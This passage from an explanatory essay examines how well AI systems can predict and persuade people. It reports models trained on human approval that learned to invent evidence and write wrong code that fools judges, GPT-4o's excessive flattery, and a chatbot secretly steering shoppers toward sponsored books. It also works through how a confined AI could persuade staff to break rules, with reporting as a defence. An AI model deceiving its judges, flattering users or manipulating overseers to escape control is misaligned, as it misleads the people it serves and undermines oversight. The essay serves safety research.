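| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

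Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The question-answering model had learned to choose evidence selectively or invent it. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' tests despite being incorrect.

The programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that judges usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one judge's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49). The reward predicted human judgement well, and training on it produced programs that fooled people. Overoptimisation of a faulty reward model can't fully explain this result, because the real judges' approval rose too.

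Wen and colleagues' results don't show that the models knew the right answers and hid them. A small model may simply have been wrong, in which case a direct translator would have reported the same mistake. Such mistakes might also explain why a classifier did no better than chance here, though it had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly. Judges with more time would probably have caught more errors, since people with no time limit provided the correct answers to the reading questions.

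Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and statements that were literally true but misleading. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes makes models agree with people at the expense of truth. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. That flattery was easy to see, but a model that was better at predicting people might flatter them without their noticing.

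### Asking only for predictions

Developers could avoid the problem by never treating the model's output as a report of what it knows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how they could safely use a model that only predicts observations, if nobody learns to elicit its latent knowledge. A language model's observations are the texts that people collect to train it. Conditioning means giving the model part of an observation, usually as a prompt, and letting it predict the rest. For example, developers could give it the start of a paper by a good safety researcher and have it predict the rest. They would be using a human simulator on purpose, and would trust the result only as much as they would trust the researcher.

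Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model. They expect training to instil prediction more reliably than a complicated goal, because prediction is a simple objective. Their predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can without trying to make later ones easier, so it has no incentive to seize computers or influence the world. People also have long experience judging other people's work.

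But a prompt doesn't always specify what developers want. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to continue a document called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also described the document as an ARC technical report, the model claimed to present a solution. Developers can only condition on what a document looks like, not on whether it is correct. Similarly, they could ask for a video that shows a diamond, but not for one in which the diamond is really there.

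They worry most that the model may predict text written by an AI instead of a human. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The better the work developers ask for, the more likely the model is to infer that an AI produced it.

Suppose the model thinks that AIs write 1% of papers on a subject. If humans and AIs are equally likely to write an ordinary paper, a prompt for an ordinary paper leaves the chance of an AI author at 1%. Now suppose that one human paper in a million would contain a convincing solution to a hard problem, compared with one AI paper in a thousand. Given a paper with a convincing solution, the chance of an AI author is

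**(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 91%**

If a tenth of those papers came from AIs that wanted to deceive their readers, about one predicted solution in eleven would be deceptive. This could happen even if the predictor had no goals and wasn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust even a human who was trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

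Developers could attach dates and web addresses to the training texts, then ask the model for work from a trusted site, dated before powerful AI existed. This lowers the 1% in the example, but a human at that time would be very unlikely to produce a brilliant solution, so the model might still favour a strange explanation. Asking for work from the future allows for more human progress but also for more powerful AIs. Predicting what those AIs would write is dangerous if they are likely to be dangerous, and there is less need for the method if they are likely to be safe. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning reduces the overall risk only if developers find a way to keep the model predicting humans. Modest requests are safer in this respect because a human could plausibly have written the answer.

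## Using predictions to influence people

A system that can predict what people will believe can also look for ways to change their beliefs. The AI in the SmartVault chose actions by predicting how the resulting video would look to a person, and a persuader can choose messages by predicting how the reader will react. The danger depends partly on whether the persuader needs to predict that particular reader almost perfectly or only needs a rough idea of what persuades people.

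### Emulating the target

In the most extreme scenario, a superintelligent AI emulates its target's brain, tries thousands of messages on the emulation and sends the real person whichever one worked best. AI Impacts argues that this kind of persuasion is impossible if brains can't be emulated. It also thinks that images or texts designed to trigger a precise reaction are less likely to work if that reaction is inherently unpredictable. It suspects that even a superintelligence couldn't persuade people much better than humans can. It suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other, but had not yet made that check.

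The argument rules out one method of persuasion, but a persuader doesn't need to know exactly how its target will respond. It only needs to know which messages are more likely to work. Suppose the effects of the possible messages on one person follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictor's scores have a correlation of r with the true effects. Sending the highest-scoring of n messages, instead of a random one, improves the effect by an average of

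**r × σ × m(n)**

where m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The table shows the improvement as a multiple of σ.

| Messages to choose from | Perfect predictor | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

Prediction has no minimum accuracy below which it becomes useless. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 gives half the benefit of a perfect one when both compare the same number of messages, and it can match a perfect predictor that compares 12 messages by comparing 1,000. Very long searches may do worse than the formula implies, because they find messages that the predictor mistakenly rates highly, as happens with reward models. The benefit also depends on σ, because if every message has nearly the same effect on someone, even a perfect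 emulation of her is of little help in choosing one.

Some messages work better than others for almost everybody. If these shared differences account for half the variance in how messages affect one person, the average effect of each message has a correlation of 0.71 (√0.5) with her responses. Choosing messages by their average effect then gets 71% of the possible benefit without using any information about her.

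### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested a weak version of this search, along with other ways to make an AI more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

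| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
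| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much people would change their minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and participants saw the one with the highest score. With this method, a small model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The reward model helped commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more consistent (a smaller σ in the formula above), so choosing the best one made less difference. They also point out that the reward model chose only among replies written with the same strategy, so a search across strategies could do better.

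The two versions of GPT-4o probably had similar amounts of training computation, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to continue text. They estimate that combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

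### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

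| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

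The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups and AI systems, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained less, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate.

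One explanation the researchers suggest is that people who see more claims are more likely to encounter an argument they find convincing. If so, a persuader can make many claims instead of learning what would convince each person. Suppose each claim has an independent 10% chance of persuading a particular reader. The chance that at least one persuades them is 72% with 12 claims and 98% with 37. A persuader who could predict which argument would work would need only one. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as people taking the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

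AI's advantage seems to be recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that voice conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person. Newer models are more capable, but the 2026 experiments also used text, which favors AI because it writes quickly. These experiments don't show that AI would persuade people better than an experienced politician speaking face to face or a friend they already trust.

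### What knowing the individual adds

The 0.43 points in the first study is an average across several personalisation methods. Some put the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it in the prompt, while others trained the chatbot or the reward model on that information plus nine demographic and political facts. No method added more than 1 point.

Other large experiments also found little benefit. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between GPT-4's personalised and general messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. Every kind of message changed opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalised messages nor conversations were clearly better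 than a single general message. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of conversation in the table. GPT-4o's 2.94-point benefit there is a 41% increase, which on a 3-point effect would be only 1.2 points, and these experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more.

Some evidence does suggest that personal information makes persuasion more effective. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between two people. Without the information they were 21% higher, which could have been chance. Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the information helped. *Persuasion with Large Language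 Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites small gains from political ads tailored to people's personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of such ads.

Personalisation means different things in these studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between making a message seem personal, giving people information about themselves, and addressing whatever determines their behaviour. Most persuasion studies personalise messages using only a participant's opinions or demographics. Digital twins given only demographics were poor at telling people apart on unfamiliar questions, so it isn't surprising that a persuader gains little from the same information.

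Even without personal data, a chatbot can read its listener's replies and adapt to them. The null results may therefore mean that people respond to much the same arguments, that the models had too little information, or that the conversation itself revealed most of what mattered. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the persuader a transcript of a two-hour interview with each listener, like those in Park and colleagues' study. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that their null result doesn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation.

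*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that had access to people's physical signals. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four arguments with the chatbot. In two of them it received their heart rate and pupil size, once secretly and once after the researchers had told them about the sensing. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and 12 of 46 without. But in the conversations with signals, the chatbot also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the measurements helped. Giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate, with the same instructions, would be a better comparison.

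### Opinions, actions and lasting effects

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05.

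A persuader therefore has to predict the outcome it wants to change. A reward model trained on changes of opinion might choose messages full of facts, but in the second experiment that strategy got the fewest signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the AI combine several techniques. The average increase was 19.7 points, so knowing in advance which strategy works best overall would have added only 4 points. Choosing the best strategy for each person might add more.

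AI can also influence how people spend money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. A sponsored title was chosen by 22% of people who used an ordinary search engine that ranked those titles higher, and by 61% of people who used a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intentions, 41% chose a sponsored title, and only about 15% reported noticing any bias.

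The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot succeeded even though it could not pick products to suit each customer. But few people care strongly which free book they get, and most participants preferred $1 to the book they had chosen. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how easily a chatbot could change a decision that matters to someone.

The effects on opinion also fade. Five to ten months after the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later. Some personalised conversations have had longer-lasting effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites dialogues in which GPT-4 addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about 21%, an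 effect that persisted after two months.

Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but this is mostly untested. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered previous conversations or had information from a survey, and others had neither. How useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated use, and much less because of personalisation. The chatbots gave advice rather than trying to persuade anyone, but the result suggests that an AI could gain people's trust without knowing much about them.

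Outside an experiment, a persuader also has to get people's attention. Participants in these studies were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have such long political conversations. If 2% of the people contacted agreed to talk, a 13-point effect on them would change the average opinion of everyone contacted by only 0.26 points. This obstacle is smaller for the developer of a popular chatbot, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. None of these experiments measured persuasion in ordinary use.

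### How much accuracy is enough

How accurately a persuader must predict people's responses depends on whom it has to persuade and what happens if it fails. Suppose an AI needs someone with access to its computers to break a rule, and a certain message would persuade 20% of such people. The message will probably fail if the AI needs one particular person. But if any of ten people would do and their responses are independent, sending it to all ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of persuading at least one, and the AI doesn't have to predict how each person will respond.

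That assumes failed attempts have no consequences. If half the people who refuse raise the alarm, and one alarm ends the attempts, the chance of success falls to about 33%. Predicting who is likely to comply, or who would report the message, then becomes much more useful. Reporting suspicious requests therefore protects people even if the AI is persuasive, because it forces the AI to predict individuals well.

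Long plans without feedback need the most accurate predictions. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets, and the consequences eventually lead to factories that can kill everybody. Even a plan with only 20 steps would work just 12% of the time if the AI predicted each step with 90% accuracy. If the AI could observe each step and retry it once after a failure, with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan 82% of the time. An AI that keeps talking to someone can get this kind of feedback, so it needs much less foresight.

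| Kind of influence | What the AI has to predict | Accuracy it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Changing average opinion on an issue | Which arguments work on most people | Low, and today's models have it |
| Steering a choice that matters little to people | How to present an option attractively | Low, and today's models have it |
| Persuading any one of many people to act | What works on a fair share of them | Low if failures are harmless, higher if they raise an alarm |
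| Making one person act against their firm wishes | That person's response to unusual messages | Probably high, unless the AI can try repeatedly |
| Controlling a long chain of events without feedback | Every response in the chain | Nearly perfect, and probably unattainable |

There is direct evidence only for the first two rows. Near-optimal prediction of individuals would matter most in the last two, which the persuasion experiments don't test. In the debate experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, but they had nothing to lose by changing a survey answer.

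### An AI that doesn't model minds

One proposed defence is to build an AI that can't predict people well. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. It could still be extremely good at engineering and other work with physical objects. The restriction is meant to stop it from manipulating its programmers, harming simulated people and modelling distant superintelligences. Limiting how well the AI understands itself might also make it harder for it to improve itself.

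The designers would need to approve a class of models of people that are clearly not conscious and not accurate enough for manipulation. They would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things people partly influence, such as a market. If the AI can modify itself, it would also have to keep these restrictions in every new version.

A simpler design uses an AI that runs known algorithms, doesn't improve itself, and needs human approval for each new subject it models. Arbital points out that the requests could overwhelm the reviewers. If the AI proposed a new kind of human model every second and each took a minute to check, 60 people would have to be checking at once. The designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, without the help of an AI that understands what people value.

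In a comment on the article, Christiano said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if the world, or whoever controlled it, were very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If an AI is safe until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

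The first objection seems even stronger now that the most useful AI systems are assistants that talk to people. The second is convincing if the AI is trying to manipulate its users, because it could look for other ways to get what it wants. That objection is less convincing if the AI only searches for whatever gets approval. Such an AI can find a misleading message without trying to deceive anyone, and a worse model of people would make this less likely. But training on approval from real people can also reward misleading answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, even if nobody gives the AI a model of its judges.

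An approved model of people has to be good enough for useful work but too crude for manipulation, and the persuasion experiments suggest that few models may meet both requirements. Today's chatbots change people's opinions with very little information about them, largely by making many claims quickly. A rule against detailed models of particular people would leave most of that ability intact. To remove it, designers would also have to limit what the AI can say, how much it can say, and to whom.

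Language models trained on human text almost certainly can't meet Arbital's conditions. People wrote the text, so predicting the next word often means predicting what a writer knows, wants or believes. A system that flagged every attempt to model something people influence would flag nearly all of the training data. Removing the ability to predict people afterwards would also be difficult. In SimBench, the models with the most general knowledge were usually the best at predicting groups, so training that erased this ability might also damage general knowledge. Teaching a model to refuse questions about people would hide the ability without removing it.

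A system trained only on physical measurements, such as the structures of proteins, would come much closer to a behaviorist genie. But it couldn't follow instructions in ordinary language, and researchers would have to teach it about the world without using textbooks. Developers can more easily train a system on text and withhold personal data, memories of past conversations and sensor readings from it. This would make it harder for the system to target a particular person, but the experiments so far suggest that it would hardly reduce the system's power to persuade people in general.
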